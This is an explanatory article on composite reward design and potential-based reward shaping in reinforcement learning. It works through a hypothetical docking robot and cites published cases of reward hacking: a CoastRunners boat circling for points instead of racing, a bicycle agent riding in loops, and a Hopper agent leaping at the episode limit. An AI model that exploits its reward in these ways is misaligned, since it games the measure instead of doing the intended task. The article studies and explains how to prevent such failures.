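# Weighted, normalised reward components and the incentives they create by accident

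## How a composite reward is put together

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number that the designer's code computes after every action. In a board game, the code can simply give 1 for a win and 0 for everything else. The reward for a walking robot or a self-steering boat is harder to write, because the designer wants the machine to arrive and also to move smoothly and save energy on the way. Designers usually combine these goals into a composite reward by measuring each one, scaling the measurements to comparable ranges, multiplying each by a weight and adding them up, often with a large one-off bonus for finishing.

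### Agents, policies and returns

The agent is the learner, and the environment is everything it acts on. Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* describes their interaction as a loop over discrete time steps. At each step the agent receives a representation of the environment's current state and takes one of the available actions. One step later it receives a reward, which is a single real number, and a new state. For a boat steering towards floating litter, the state might hold the boat's speed and turning rate and the litter's distance and bearing, and the action would be the thrust of the boat's two propellers. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions, or into probabilities of actions. In current systems it is nearly always a neural network. An episode is one run of the task, from a starting state until something such as success, a crash or a time limit ends it.

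Training does not maximise the reward of any single step. It maximises the return, which is the sum of rewards over the episode, usually with later rewards discounted:

return = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.90 if it arrives in ten steps, 0.37 if it arrives in a hundred, and less than 0.01 if it arrives in five hundred. Practitioners treat 1/(1 − γ) steps as a rough horizon. At γ = 0.99 this is 100 steps, or two seconds for a robot that chooses an action fifty times a second.

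A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return, which is the return averaged over chance events in the environment and in the policy itself. Changing the reward function or the discount factor can therefore change which policy is optimal. Some changes have no such effect. For example, multiplying every reward by the same positive number scales all returns equally and keeps their order.

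An agent may behave badly because the reward rates that behaviour highest, or because training, which only approximates the optimum, failed to find something better. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a Sony AI paper by MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, covers how to diagnose such failures. It lists unbalanced objectives as one of several causes, along with state information too poor for accurate prediction, too little exploration, and a network too small for the task.

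### The weighted sum

In general form, the composite reward for one step is

r = w₁·f₁(x₁) + w₂·f₂(x₂) + … + wₙ·fₙ(xₙ) + B (on success only)

Each x is a raw measurement, such as a distance in metres. Each f is a bounding function that turns the measurement into a component with a fixed range, usually 0 to 1. Each w is a weight, and B is the terminal bonus, a one-off reward the agent receives when the episode ends in success. Penalties take the same form with a minus sign.

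A common bounding function is exp(−error²/σ²). It equals 1 when the error is zero and falls towards 0 as the error grows, and σ sets how fast it falls. If σ is 0.5 metres per second, a robot that misses its target speed by 0.25 m/s earns 0.78 of the component's maximum. It earns 0.37 if it misses by 0.5 m/s and 0.02 if it misses by 1 m/s.

A composite reward adds its components together, but each component can be as non-linear as the designer likes, as MacGlashan and colleagues point out. They also use the fact that a policy's expected return is the weighted sum of its expected returns on each component. An engineer can therefore see which component supplies most of the return, and can work out the same policy's return under other weights.

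### What each part is for

The terminal bonus is the component closest to what the designer wants, and in principle it could be the only reward. But an agent that starts with random behaviour may never succeed by chance, in which case every episode gives the same reward and the agent has nothing to learn from. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) lists this problem, called reward sparsity, first among its pitfalls.

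Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, measured how much the choice of reward components matters. They trained more than 500 policies to control a simulated human arm with 26 muscles, using a reward with three parts: a bonus for success, a penalty for distance from the target, and a penalty for effort. In one task the arm had to press whichever of four buttons matched a colour on a display. With the bonus alone, the agent learned to press almost nothing but the green button. With the distance term alone, the finger touched the correct button from the side without pressing it. Success stayed below 25% in both cases, but came close to 100% when the two were combined without an effort penalty. In a harder task, parking a toy car with a joystick, success was 0% with bonuses alone, 40% with distance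 alone and 100% with both.

The bonus-only results come from a single training run per setting, but the same pattern appeared in both pointing and typing. It did not appear when the finger had to follow a moving target. In that task the agent received the bonus at every step the finger was inside the target, so the bonus was no longer sparse and, as one would expect, worked well alone.

Enough experience can also make up for a sparse reward. OpenAI Five learned the team video game Dota 2 and beat the world champions in 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that a small-scale run of the system, rewarded only for winning and losing, reached a skill rating of 155, against 100 for a hand-written program. It needed far more play than the version with a detailed reward. It also needed a horizon of one hour instead of three minutes, so that a win at the end could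 influence moves near the beginning.

Bounding a reward mainly helps the algorithm learn. Most algorithms train a network to predict future return, and these networks learn poorly when the numbers are very large or vary widely. *D3DWA* (2026), on robot navigation, therefore divides an existing reward by 100, which keeps the prediction targets in a range the network can track without changing the optimal policy. *Learning to Walk from Three Minutes of Real-World Data* (2024) normalises more deliberately, with weights and exponentials that make a step at 1 metre per second worth about 1.0 if every other term is at its maximum. The speed term is linear, with a weight of 0.42 and no upper limit, so a faster robot could earn more than 1.0.

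Weights express priorities, but they also convert units, and the two functions are easy to confuse. The legged-robot reward in *HORIZON* (2026) has a weight of −5.0 on the squared error in body height and −2.5 × 10⁻⁷ on a joint-acceleration term. The second weight is so small because squared accelerations are very large numbers, not because height matters twenty million times as much.

### Published rewards of this kind

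Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMimic*, trained simulated characters to copy recorded movements, from walking to backflips. Their imitation reward is the recipe at its tidiest:

0.65 × pose + 0.10 × joint velocity + 0.15 × hands and feet + 0.10 × centre of mass

Each component is an exponential of a squared error, and the weights add up to 1, so the reward for each step is between 0 and 1. Some components fall more steeply with error than others. One hand 10 centimetres out of place cuts its component to 0.67, while a centre of mass 10 centimetres out still scores 0.90. There is no terminal bonus, since walking has no end point. A fall ends the episode, and the character gets no reward for the rest of it. This works as a penalty because every upright step would have added some reward.

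Rewards for legged robots brought in more terms. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained a four-legged robot to cross stairs and rubble with a reward that sums nine terms. Two are bounded exponentials that reward following the commanded velocity (weight 1) and turning rate (weight 0.5). Six are penalties with no lower limit, including those for bouncing (weight 4), abrupt changes of command (0.25) and joint torque (0.00002). The ninth, with weight 2, rewards keeping the feet in the air longer, because longer steps look better.

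OpenAI Five's reward, from 2019, gave each of a set of game events its own weight. A win was worth 5, losing a hero −1, and each unit of gold gained 0.006. Destroying a barracks was worth 6, more than a win, but the designers multiplied every reward except the win by 0.6 for every ten minutes of play, so after half an hour a barracks was worth about 1.3. Some rewards offset others. For example, killing an enemy hero carried a reward of −0.6 because the gold and experience that came with the kill already earned so much reward.

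The form is still current. The July 2026 reward in *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026) has five tracking exponentials much like DeepMimic's, plus 1.0 for every step the robot stays up and a penalty of 10 for each joint past its limit. A version with a terminal bonus comes from Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception*, who trained a small boat to collect floating waste, with γ = 0.99:

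| Component | Value per step | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Progress towards the target | metres gained | 1.0 |
| Turning towards the target | change in the cosine of the bearing | 5.0 |
| Pointing almost straight at it | 0 to 1 | 0.01 |
| Thruster effort | squared commands, scaled | −0.1 |
| Speed outside 0–0.6 m/s | 0 down to −1 | 1.0 |
| Time | 1 | −0.05 |
| Coming within 0.1 m of the target | 1, once | 10.0 |

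Targets in training were 1 to 10 metres away. A boat that starts 10 metres from its target therefore receives nearly as much reward for covering the distance as for arriving, before discounting.

### What the designer wants and what the formula pays

The true objective is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. The proxy reward is the number that training maximises. For the boat, the true objective is to get waste into the net, which can catch anything within 0.30 metres of the boat's centre. Batista and colleagues deliberately made the training margin strict, so the reward is given only within 0.1 metres. In field trials, they counted a pass within 0.15 metres as a success. They judged the finished policy on six measurements, including time, energy and success rate, and not on the training reward.

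*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) defines an agent's reward signal as capturing the designer's goal if it ranks any two policies in the same order as the designer does. A proxy can get every absolute amount wrong and still meet this condition. It fails if it ranks any policy above one the designer prefers, and the failure becomes serious if the misplaced policy is the one the proxy ranks highest.

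Many goals can't be measured directly, so some gap between a goal and what the reward measures is hard to avoid. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) propose starting from fundamental objectives, such as fewer collisions or less discomfort for passengers, and then choosing measurable "outcome variables" to stand in for them, such as peak acceleration or jerk for collisions. Even a sensible proxy like this can mislead, because an emergency stop that prevents a crash also produces a high peak. When an agent can game one proxy, they recommend using several, chosen so that gaming all of them at once requires something close to the intended behaviour.

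Outcome measures also need to be separated from shaping rewards, which designers add to guide learning rather than to measure the result. MacGlashan and colleagues divide the reward in Lunar Lander, a standard test problem in which a spacecraft must touch down on a pad, into outcomes (landing, crashing and burning fuel) and shaping rewards (staying upright, nearing the pad and moving slowly). When they measured each component's influence on the agent's decisions, the landing reward contributed almost nothing in the earliest part of training.

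Sutton and Barto advise in *Reinforcement Learning* that a goal should specify what we want to achieve and not how, but a shaping reward is usually based on a theory about how. Ibrahim and colleagues use "shaping" for changes that speed up learning without altering the optimal policy. This property has been proved only for particular constructions, chiefly those built on a potential function, which assigns a score to each state. OpenAI Five's designers said that their reward was loosely modelled on such functions and that the guarantees did not apply.

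*SCoCaT* (2026) compares three rewards for the same spacecraft docking manoeuvre. The sparse reward gives 1 if the craft ends the episode within tolerance of the port, and 0 otherwise. The second is also given only at the end, but it scales with the craft's closeness and alignment. The dense reward is given throughout the episode and is used for the main results. *From Orbit Matching to Docking* (2026) sorts its many reward terms into four groups, which cover progress, motion regulation, precision, and efficiency and outcome. Only the terminal success-or-failure term in the last group rewards docking itself.

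### The docking robot

A simpler, hypothetical robot has the same problem in a form small enough to work out by hand. It must drive up to a charging dock and connect. Being connected is the true objective. At every step before that, the robot earns

0.5 × proximity + 0.3 × smoothness + 0.2 × speed compliance

Each component lies between 0 and 1. Proximity rises as the robot nears the dock, smoothness is 1 when its motion has no jerks, and speed compliance is 1 when it keeps to the speed limit. The weights add up to 1, so the weighted sum is at most 1 per step. Docking gives a terminal bonus of 100 and ends the episode, after which the robot receives no more reward. The discount factor is 0.99.

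Proximity is a shaping reward, smoothness and speed compliance describe how the robot should move, and only the bonus depends on the outcome. Suppose the robot stops just beside the dock without connecting. Its proximity is 0.95, and because it is standing still, its smoothness and speed compliance are both 1. It earns 0.475 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.975 per step.

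## Shaping rewards that can be collected again and again

The proximity term contributes 0.475 of the parked robot's 0.975 reward per step. The robot receives this on every step it spends nearby, whether or not it is still getting closer. Over an endless episode at γ = 0.99, the discounted sum of these proximity rewards is 47.5.

A designer could reward the change in proximity instead. The robot would then receive 0.75 for driving from a proximity of 0.2 to 0.95, and nothing for staying there. This works only if backing away loses as much reward as approaching gains. If retreating carries no penalty, the robot can reverse, approach again and collect the same reward a second time.

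### The bicycle and the boat

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned reward on the part of each lap that took it towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

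*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrates the problem with a row of four positions leading to a goal. Each move between neighbouring positions gives a reward of −1, the final move into the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting, so going straight to the goal earns 97. If each of the three moves to the right earns an extra 3, the direct route earns 106. But a move to the right followed by a move back then earns 2 − 1 = 1, and the agent can earn more by repeating that pair forever than by reaching the goal.

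The best-known later case comes from the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the game's score, which players earn by hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon and drove in a large circle, timing each lap to knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but still scored on average 20% more than human players.

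DeepMind (2020) classes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. That fits if finishing quickly counts as the underlying reward and the targets as an addition to it. But the agent learned from the game's score, which does not directly reward progress around the course. Randløv and Alstrøm had a goal and added a faulty hint, whereas the boat-race agent had little besides the hint to learn from. This difference matters because the remedy protects a reward that already expresses the goal.

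### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several well-known shaping failures to one missing property and gave a form of shaping that has it. The designer first scores every state with a potential function Φ. For a move from state s to state s′, the agent then receives, on top of its ordinary reward,

F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

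The theorem is that adding F to the ordinary (base) reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged for any Φ, including a badly chosen one.

The proof needs only a sum in which nearly everything cancels. Let Φ₀, Φ₁, Φ₂ and so on be the potentials of the states the agent passes through. Over n steps, the discounted shaping rewards are

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) + … + γⁿ⁻¹(γΦₙ − Φₙ₋₁)

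The first bracket contains +γΦ₁ and the second contributes −γΦ₁. The second contributes +γ²Φ₂ and the third −γ²Φ₂, and so on down the line. Only the two ends survive:

γⁿΦₙ − Φ₀

If the task never ends and Φ is bounded, γⁿΦₙ shrinks to zero as n grows, leaving −Φ₀, which depends only on where the agent started. From a given starting state, shaping therefore shifts every policy's return by the same amount and preserves the ranking of policies. As Klassen notes, this holds for all policies, not just the best one, so a policy that falls 2 points short of the optimum without shaping falls exactly 2 points short with it.

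The same cancellation fixes the bicycle example. Klassen gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A move to the right still gains 3, but a move to the left now loses 3, so going there and back gives a total reward of −2, as it did before shaping. Some steps of a loop may still earn a positive shaping reward. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the theorem is sometimes misdescribed on this point, and that it rules out raising the total return by looping.

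The γ in the formula is easy to leave out, but without it an agent can again collect a small reward by moving back and forth. Suppose the docking robot receives Φ(s′) − Φ(s), with Φ equal to proximity, and moves from 0.5 to 0.95 and back. It gains 0.45 and loses 0.45 one step later, which is discounted to 0.4455, so each round trip yields a net gain of 0.0045. In general, dropping γ is the same as adding (1 − γ)·Φ(s′) to every step, which is a small reward for being in a good state.

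The leftover from omitting the discount is sometimes harmless. The litter-collecting boat of Batista and colleagues receives a reward for each metre gained, which is an undiscounted difference with Φ equal to minus the distance. At γ = 0.99, the leftover is a penalty of 0.01 per step for each metre remaining. Five metres away, that is 0.05 per step, the same as the reward's explicit time penalty, and it encourages the behaviour the boat's designers want.

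### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any added reward that is not potential-based may make a suboptimal policy score best. Readers tend to overinterpret this result. Many non-potential rewards are harmless in a particular task, but they are not guaranteed to be safe under all possible transition dynamics (the rules for how actions change the state).

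In Klassen's row of positions, the flat reward of 3 for each move to the right would be safe if the agent could not move left, since every ride to the goal would collect exactly 9. The same reward fails once the agent can turn round. A designer who knows every route through an environment can sometimes use such a reward safely, but few designers of robots or games know every route, and reinforcement learners are good at finding routes nobody thought of.

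*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) strengthens the converse by proving that potential-based shaping remains the only safe additive form even when the optimal policy has to be preserved under only a much smaller set of transition dynamics. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises the full set of reward transformations that preserve optimal policies.

### The docking robot with a potential

The designer can remove the proximity component from the docking robot's weighted sum and use proximity as the potential instead. In this example, the robot starts at a proximity of 0.2, reaches 0.95 in three steps and then docks. The designer sets the potential of the docked state to 0.

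| Move | Shaping reward | After discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 → 0.5 | 0.2950 | 0.2950 |
| 0.5 → 0.8 | 0.2920 | 0.2891 |
| 0.8 → 0.95 | 0.1405 | 0.1377 |
| 0.95 → docked (potential 0) | −0.9500 | −0.9218 |
| Total | | −0.2000 |

The total is minus the starting potential, as the proof requires. A robot that starts in the same place and never docks also ends up with −0.2.

Beside the dock, each step of waiting earns 0.99 × 0.95 − 0.95 = −0.0095, and an endless wait adds up to a discounted total of −0.95. Docking at once earns the same amount, 0 − 0.95 = −0.95. The shaping favours neither, so the choice depends only on the rest of the reward. Under the original component, the same wait was worth 47.5.

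The last row of the table looks perverse because the robot receives its largest penalty at the moment of success. The penalty in effect cancels the shaping rewards it collected on the way in. The bonus of 100 outweighs the penalty here, but in a task where reaching the goal earns 1 and the potential rises to 5, the final step would give a reward of about -4. The optimal policy would still be the same, but early in training a learner might well conclude that it should avoid the goal.

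### Potentials at the end of an episode

Everything above assumed an endless task or a final potential of zero. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) examines episodes that stop after n steps with a nonzero potential. The leftover term γⁿΦₙ depends on where the agent ends up, so it acts as an extra reward for ending in some places rather than others.

His example has two exits. One has a base reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a base reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with potential 0, the shaped rewards are 1000γ for the worthless exit and 100 + 10γ for the good one. The worthless exit gives the larger shaped reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, as practically every discount factor in use is.

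Grześ had earlier proposed setting the shaping reward on the final move to zero. He withdrew the proposal because a designer can place the same lopsided potentials one step before the exits and get the same result. The working fix sets the potential itself to zero in whatever state the episode stops. That state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it.

This goes wrong most easily with crashes. Suppose the designer sets the potential of the docked state to zero but forgets that a collision also ends the episode. A robot that rams the dock from a proximity of 0.95 then keeps its potential and loses only 0.0095 instead of 0.95. With a docking bonus of 100, that error is too small to matter, but it grows with the scale of the potential. If the designer multiplies proximity by 200 to strengthen the guidance, the collision earns −1.9 and docking earns 100 − 190 = −90. Ramming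 the dock is now the better policy, although the base reward gives nothing for it. If both final states have zero potential, the collision earns −190 and docking earns −90, which restores the original gap of 100.

Time limits count as endings too. If an episode stops after 100 steps and the potential is not set to zero, a robot waiting at a potential of 0.95 gains the equivalent of 0.35 just for being near the dock at the end. With several learning agents, Grześ adds, the leftover potential can create a new Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone.

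### A head start for the learner's estimates

Shaping does not alter which policy is best, so its only value is in how it affects learning. Wiewiora worked out this effect for a large family of algorithms in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011, first published in 2003). These algorithms keep a table of Q-values, which are estimates of the future return from taking a given action in a given state. After each action, they move its estimate a fraction of the way towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state.

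Wiewiora compared two learners. One receives the shaping reward and starts from ordinary Q-values. The other receives no shaping, but its initial Q-value for every action in state s is higher by Φ(s). For the shaped learner, the difference to be corrected is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The unshaped learner's discounted estimate of the next state includes γΦ(s′), and its estimate of the current state includes Φ(s), so the two tables always change by identical amounts given the same experience. The learners also behave the same way, because the usual methods of choosing actions depend only on the differences between action values in a state, and adding the same amount to every value leaves those differences unchanged. Shaping with a potential is therefore equivalent to giving the learner an initial estimate of each state's value.

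The effect on learning speed therefore depends on the initial estimates. If they lie below the true values, a learner may need time exponential in the size of the problem to first reach the goal, according to earlier results that Wiewiora cites. With optimistic estimates in a deterministic environment, the time is only polynomial. For small problems with discrete states, Wiewiora advised setting the initial values in the table and leaving the reward unchanged. Bahrpeyma adds that the equivalence is a result about tables and should not be extended to neural networks without qualification.

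In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) tested how much the initial Q-values matter even when the potential is perfect. Their agent had to cross a 25-by-25 grid, and the potential of each square was its true optimal value. Every optimal move then has a shaped reward of zero and every other move less than zero, so the agent could choose the best move from the immediate reward alone. When the initial Q-values were 1 or −1, the agent still had not converged after 100,000 training steps. It learned quickly with both 0 and 0.01, but took much longer to converge with 0.

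One proposal is to add a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state, as a substitute for choosing better initial values in a neural network. The constant is irrelevant in the idealised theory, but it measurably improved learning in the accompanying experiments. The potential must still be zero at the end of the episode, so a large shift can make every ending look attractive or every ending look bad.

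They also show that a continuous potential always gives some wrong signals. With positive potentials, a small enough improvement earns a negative shaping reward, because discounting lowers the reward by more than the improvement raises it. At a proximity of 0.90, the docking robot has to gain more than 0.0091 in a step to get a positive shaping reward. If it gains only 0.005, its shaping reward is -0.004, even though it moved in the right direction.

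Experimental evidence that potential-based shaping speeds up learning is mixed. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, a 2025 paper, reviews earlier findings that, for agents that explore with occasional random actions, learning efficiency depends on how optimistic the initial values are relative to the potential, and not directly on the shaping. Certain kinds of shaping provably help agents that build a model of their environment. The gain may be slight on machines with many joints, whether simulated or real. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared the method with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and found only marginal benefits in convergence speed. But the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to how the designers scaled them, which may be more useful to anyone who has to tune the weights.

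### Potentials that depend on actions or change over time

Designers often want to give advice about actions ("turn left here") as well as states. They can do this by giving each pair of state and action its own potential Φ(s, a). The cancellation still works, but the −Φ(s, a) left over from the start now differs between the actions the agent is choosing from. Suppose two actions are truly worth 10 and 9, and the designer has given the better one a potential of 3 and the other 0. The learned values are then 7 and 9, so an agent that picks the larger value chooses the worse action. The agent has to add each action's potential back to its learned value before it chooses.

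Potentials can also change during training. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the guarantee survives if the formula uses the current potential at each end of the move, γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s), where k counts training steps. The number added on entering a state must equal the number subtracted on leaving it. Many modern algorithms can break this condition because they store old moves in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly. If the code updates only the arrival state's potential, Bahrpeyma explains, the terms no longer cancel and the proof fails. Recomputing both with the latest potential restores a valid shaping reward at that moment. However, the learner then faces a slightly different problem each time the potential changes, and the theorem does not show how well it copes.

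### The attempt to make any advice safe

It is easier for a person to say "reward moves to the right" than to write a potential, which requires scoring every state consistently. Dynamic potential-based advice was designed to take any advice reward, learn a potential from it during training, and use that potential for shaping. The original claim was that the optimal policy would not change as long as the learned potential started at zero.

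Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) showed in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* that this is false. The method learns Φ(s, a) as the long-run value of the advice with its sign reversed. Once Φ has settled, γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals the original advice reward on average, so the agent receives the same unsafe reward as if the advice had been added directly. To recover the right policy, the agent would have to add Φ back when choosing actions. The method's inventors used Φ's initial value, zero, for this correction, but the correction needed at any later time is Φ's value at that time, which is no longer zero.

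The error had escaped notice because the original experiments used only good advice. In one experiment, the agent crosses a 20-by-20 grid from the top left corner to the bottom right, and the advice pays 1 for every move right or down. Behboudian and colleagues reproduced the faster learning in this task and in a pole-balancing task. They then derived the correct adjustment and found that the corrected method was safe but no longer sped up learning when the advice was good.

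Their replacement, policy invariant explicit shaping, does not use potentials for the advice. It learns the value of the advice separately, uses it to bias the agent's choices early in training, and reduces that bias to zero over time. In their experiments, the agent learned faster from useful advice and still reached the optimal policy when the advice was misleading. This protection against bad advice comes from removing the bias, so the agent needs enough training afterwards to unlearn bad habits.

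Exploration bonuses pose the same problem on a larger scale. They reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states, which helps when the base reward is very rare, but the agent can pursue novelty for its own sake. In Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with few rewards and many ways to die, agents trained with these bonuses develop a risky behaviour that researchers call "dancing with skulls". One family of safe methods cancels all the bonuses with a penalty at the last step of the episode. With γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 after 1,000 steps takes a penalty of about 23,000, which may explain why such methods struggle in long games.

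Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested these methods and the explicit shaping of Behboudian and colleagues in Montezuma's Revenge. None of them beat an agent trained with the plain, unsafe bonus, but the paper's own method did. It uses the learner's estimates of future base reward and future bonus, and adjusts a bonus only where it would make a worse action look better or a better one look worse. The paper also proves that some of the shaping rewards this method allows cannot take the potential form, which is consistent with the 1999 converse because the method uses knowledge of the particular task. Because that knowledge comes from learned estimates, the guarantee is weaker in practice than one that rests on cancellation alone. Bahrpeyma lists the further assumption that the training algorithm settles on stable policies.

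### A safe hint on top of a wrong reward

The strongest recent case for potentials is that they tolerate bad information. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) replaced the expert with a small model that can interpret images. The model was given pairs of pictures of a robot's workspace, with a one-line description of the task, and asked which picture was closer to the goal. Its answers were used to train a scoring model, whose output became the potential. The potential was limited to the range from 0 to 0.9 and set to zero in terminal states. Reaching the goal earns 1, so the total reward for that final step is always positive.

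Small models give less accurate answers than large ones. An earlier method used a score based on such answers directly as the reward, so wrong answers could teach the agent the wrong task. When the score is used as a potential instead, wrong answers slow training. In simulated manipulation tasks, agents given this potential still learned from fewer samples than agents without it.

The theorem concerns optimal policies, but real training stops short of them. After a million steps, a misleading potential can leave an agent with a worse policy than it would have had without shaping, even though the two policies would agree in the limit. Müller and Kudenko's grid is a mild example, where training with a perfect potential and an unlucky starting value did not converge in 100,000 steps.

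A potential also cannot repair the reward it is added to, because it preserves that reward's ranking of policies, including any mistakes. In CoastRunners, circling in the lagoon scores higher than finishing the race, and adding a well-made potential for progress around the course would not change that order. Müller and Kudenko write in their 2025 paper that, in goal-seeking tasks, the incentive to end the episode at the goal has to come from the original reward.

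For the docking robot, turning proximity into a potential removes that component's 0.475 per step. But smoothness and speed compliance belong to the base reward and still give a stationary robot 0.5 per step. Whether that adds up to more than the bonus of 100 depends on how long the episode lasts and how heavily future rewards are discounted.

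## Terminal bonuses, episode length and discounting

Under its original reward, the docking robot has to give up a steady 0.975 per step to collect its bonus of 100.

### When finishing beats waiting

Let r be the reward per step for waiting and B the terminal bonus. A robot that finishes now gets B. A robot that waits one step and then finishes gets r + γB. Finishing now is better if B > r + γB, which rearranges to

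B > r/(1 − γ)

The right-hand side, L, is also the value of waiting forever, because r + γr + γ²r + … = r/(1 − γ). A robot that waits k steps and then finishes gets L + γᵏ(B − L). Each step of delay lowers the return if B is larger than L and raises it if B is smaller, in which case the best policy is never to finish. No intermediate amount of waiting is optimal, so a small change in B, r or γ can switch the robot from docking at once to never docking.

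At γ = 0.99, waiting beside the dock is worth 0.975/0.01 = 97.5. The bonus is 100, so the robot docks, but the difference is only 2.5. At γ = 0.995, waiting is worth 195, so the robot never docks. The two options are worth the same at γ = 0.99025.

Designers often change γ for reasons unrelated to the bonus. They may raise it so that the robot plans further ahead, or because it now acts more often. If the robot acts twice as often, γ has to rise to about 0.995 to cover the same number of seconds. Waiting is then worth about 195, unless the designer also halves the rewards per step.

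The weighted sum in this example is at most 1 per step, so a bonus of 1/(1 − γ) is enough wherever the robot might wait. That is 100 at γ = 0.99, 200 at 0.995 and 1,000 at 0.999. The designer can also reduce the reward for waiting. With proximity as a potential, the robot still receives 0.5 per step, so waiting is worth 50 at γ = 0.99 and exactly as much as docking at 0.995. A time penalty is simpler. The litter-collecting boat of Batista and colleagues receives at most 0.01 per step for pointing at its target and loses 0.05 per step for time. Sitting still and facing the litter therefore loses at least 0.04 per step, so waiting can never be worth more than the boat's bonus of 10.

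### Time limits

Many tasks have no discounting but stop after a fixed number of steps. If the docking robot can only dock immediately or wait until the episode ends, it waits whenever 103 or more steps remain, because 103 × 0.975 is 100.4, which exceeds the docking bonus of 100. A robot that knows how much time is left can do better by waiting until the last step to dock. With 200 steps remaining, it earns 194 from 199 steps of waiting and 100 from docking, for a total of 294.

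Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a two-state task. The agent can stay where it is for no reward, or jump for a reward of 1 into a trap that gives a reward of −1 on every later step. The best policy is to jump on the last step. An agent that doesn't observe the remaining time cannot learn this, and the best it can do is stay put. The remaining time is part of the state in such a task, so they argue that the agent should receive it as an input.

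In tests on 19 simulated control tasks, with ten training runs each, adding a clock to the agent's input made learning better and more stable. It also changed how the agent behaved in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward and for staying up. With 300-step episodes, the agent with the clock learned to throw itself forward just before the end, since a fall after the limit did not reduce its reward. Without the clock and without discounting, the agent learned to stay in place and collect the reward for staying up.

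A leap at the finish is correct if the task really lasts 300 steps. Often the limit is only there to let training restart from varied positions, in which case the learner must not treat a timeout as an ending. At a true ending there is no next state, so the discounted estimate of future return that most learners add to the reward is zero. Code that also sets it to zero at a timeout teaches the agent that no more reward was available. Pardo and colleagues keep the estimate at timeouts, a method they call partial-episode bootstrapping. A Hopper agent trained this way on episodes of only 200 steps went on to hop for at least a million steps, or two simulated hours. *Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020) reports large gains from the same correction with a different algorithm, particularly for the simulated robots that reached the time limit most often.

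Bootstrapping at timeouts can also expose a fault in the reward that the time limit had hidden. For the docking robot at γ = 0.995 with 100-step episodes, waiting out the episode is worth only 77 if timeouts count as endings, so docking at once looks better. With bootstrapping, waiting is worth 195 again, which is more than docking at once.

In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox recommends leaving discounting out of the definition of any task that ends and using a discount factor only inside the learning algorithm. Knox argues that people do not judge outcomes by exponential decay and that an undiscounted return is easier to interpret. This suits a reward of −1 per step until the goal, whose return is the travel time with a minus sign. But with the docking robot's reward and no time limit, an undiscounted return would make waiting infinitely valuable.

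### The sign of the reward per step

A reward that is positive at every step favours long episodes, and one that is negative at every step favours short ones. *DeepMimic*'s characters avoid falling because a fall stops them from collecting more reward. The docking robot loiters for the same reason, and a designer might try to fix this by subtracting 1 from the reward at every step before the end.

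Suppose that the robot can also tip over, which ends the episode with a penalty of 10. A robot that has not found the dock, and is too far away to earn anything for proximity, gets 0.5 per step for smoothness and speed compliance. After the subtraction it loses 0.5 per step. The returns at γ = 0.99 are:

| Behaviour | Original reward | 1 subtracted from each step | 1 subtracted from each step and 100 from each ending |
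|---|---|---|---|
| Dock at once | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Wait beside the dock forever | 97.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Wander forever without finding the dock | 50 | −50 | −50 |
| Tip over at once | −10 | −10 | −110 |

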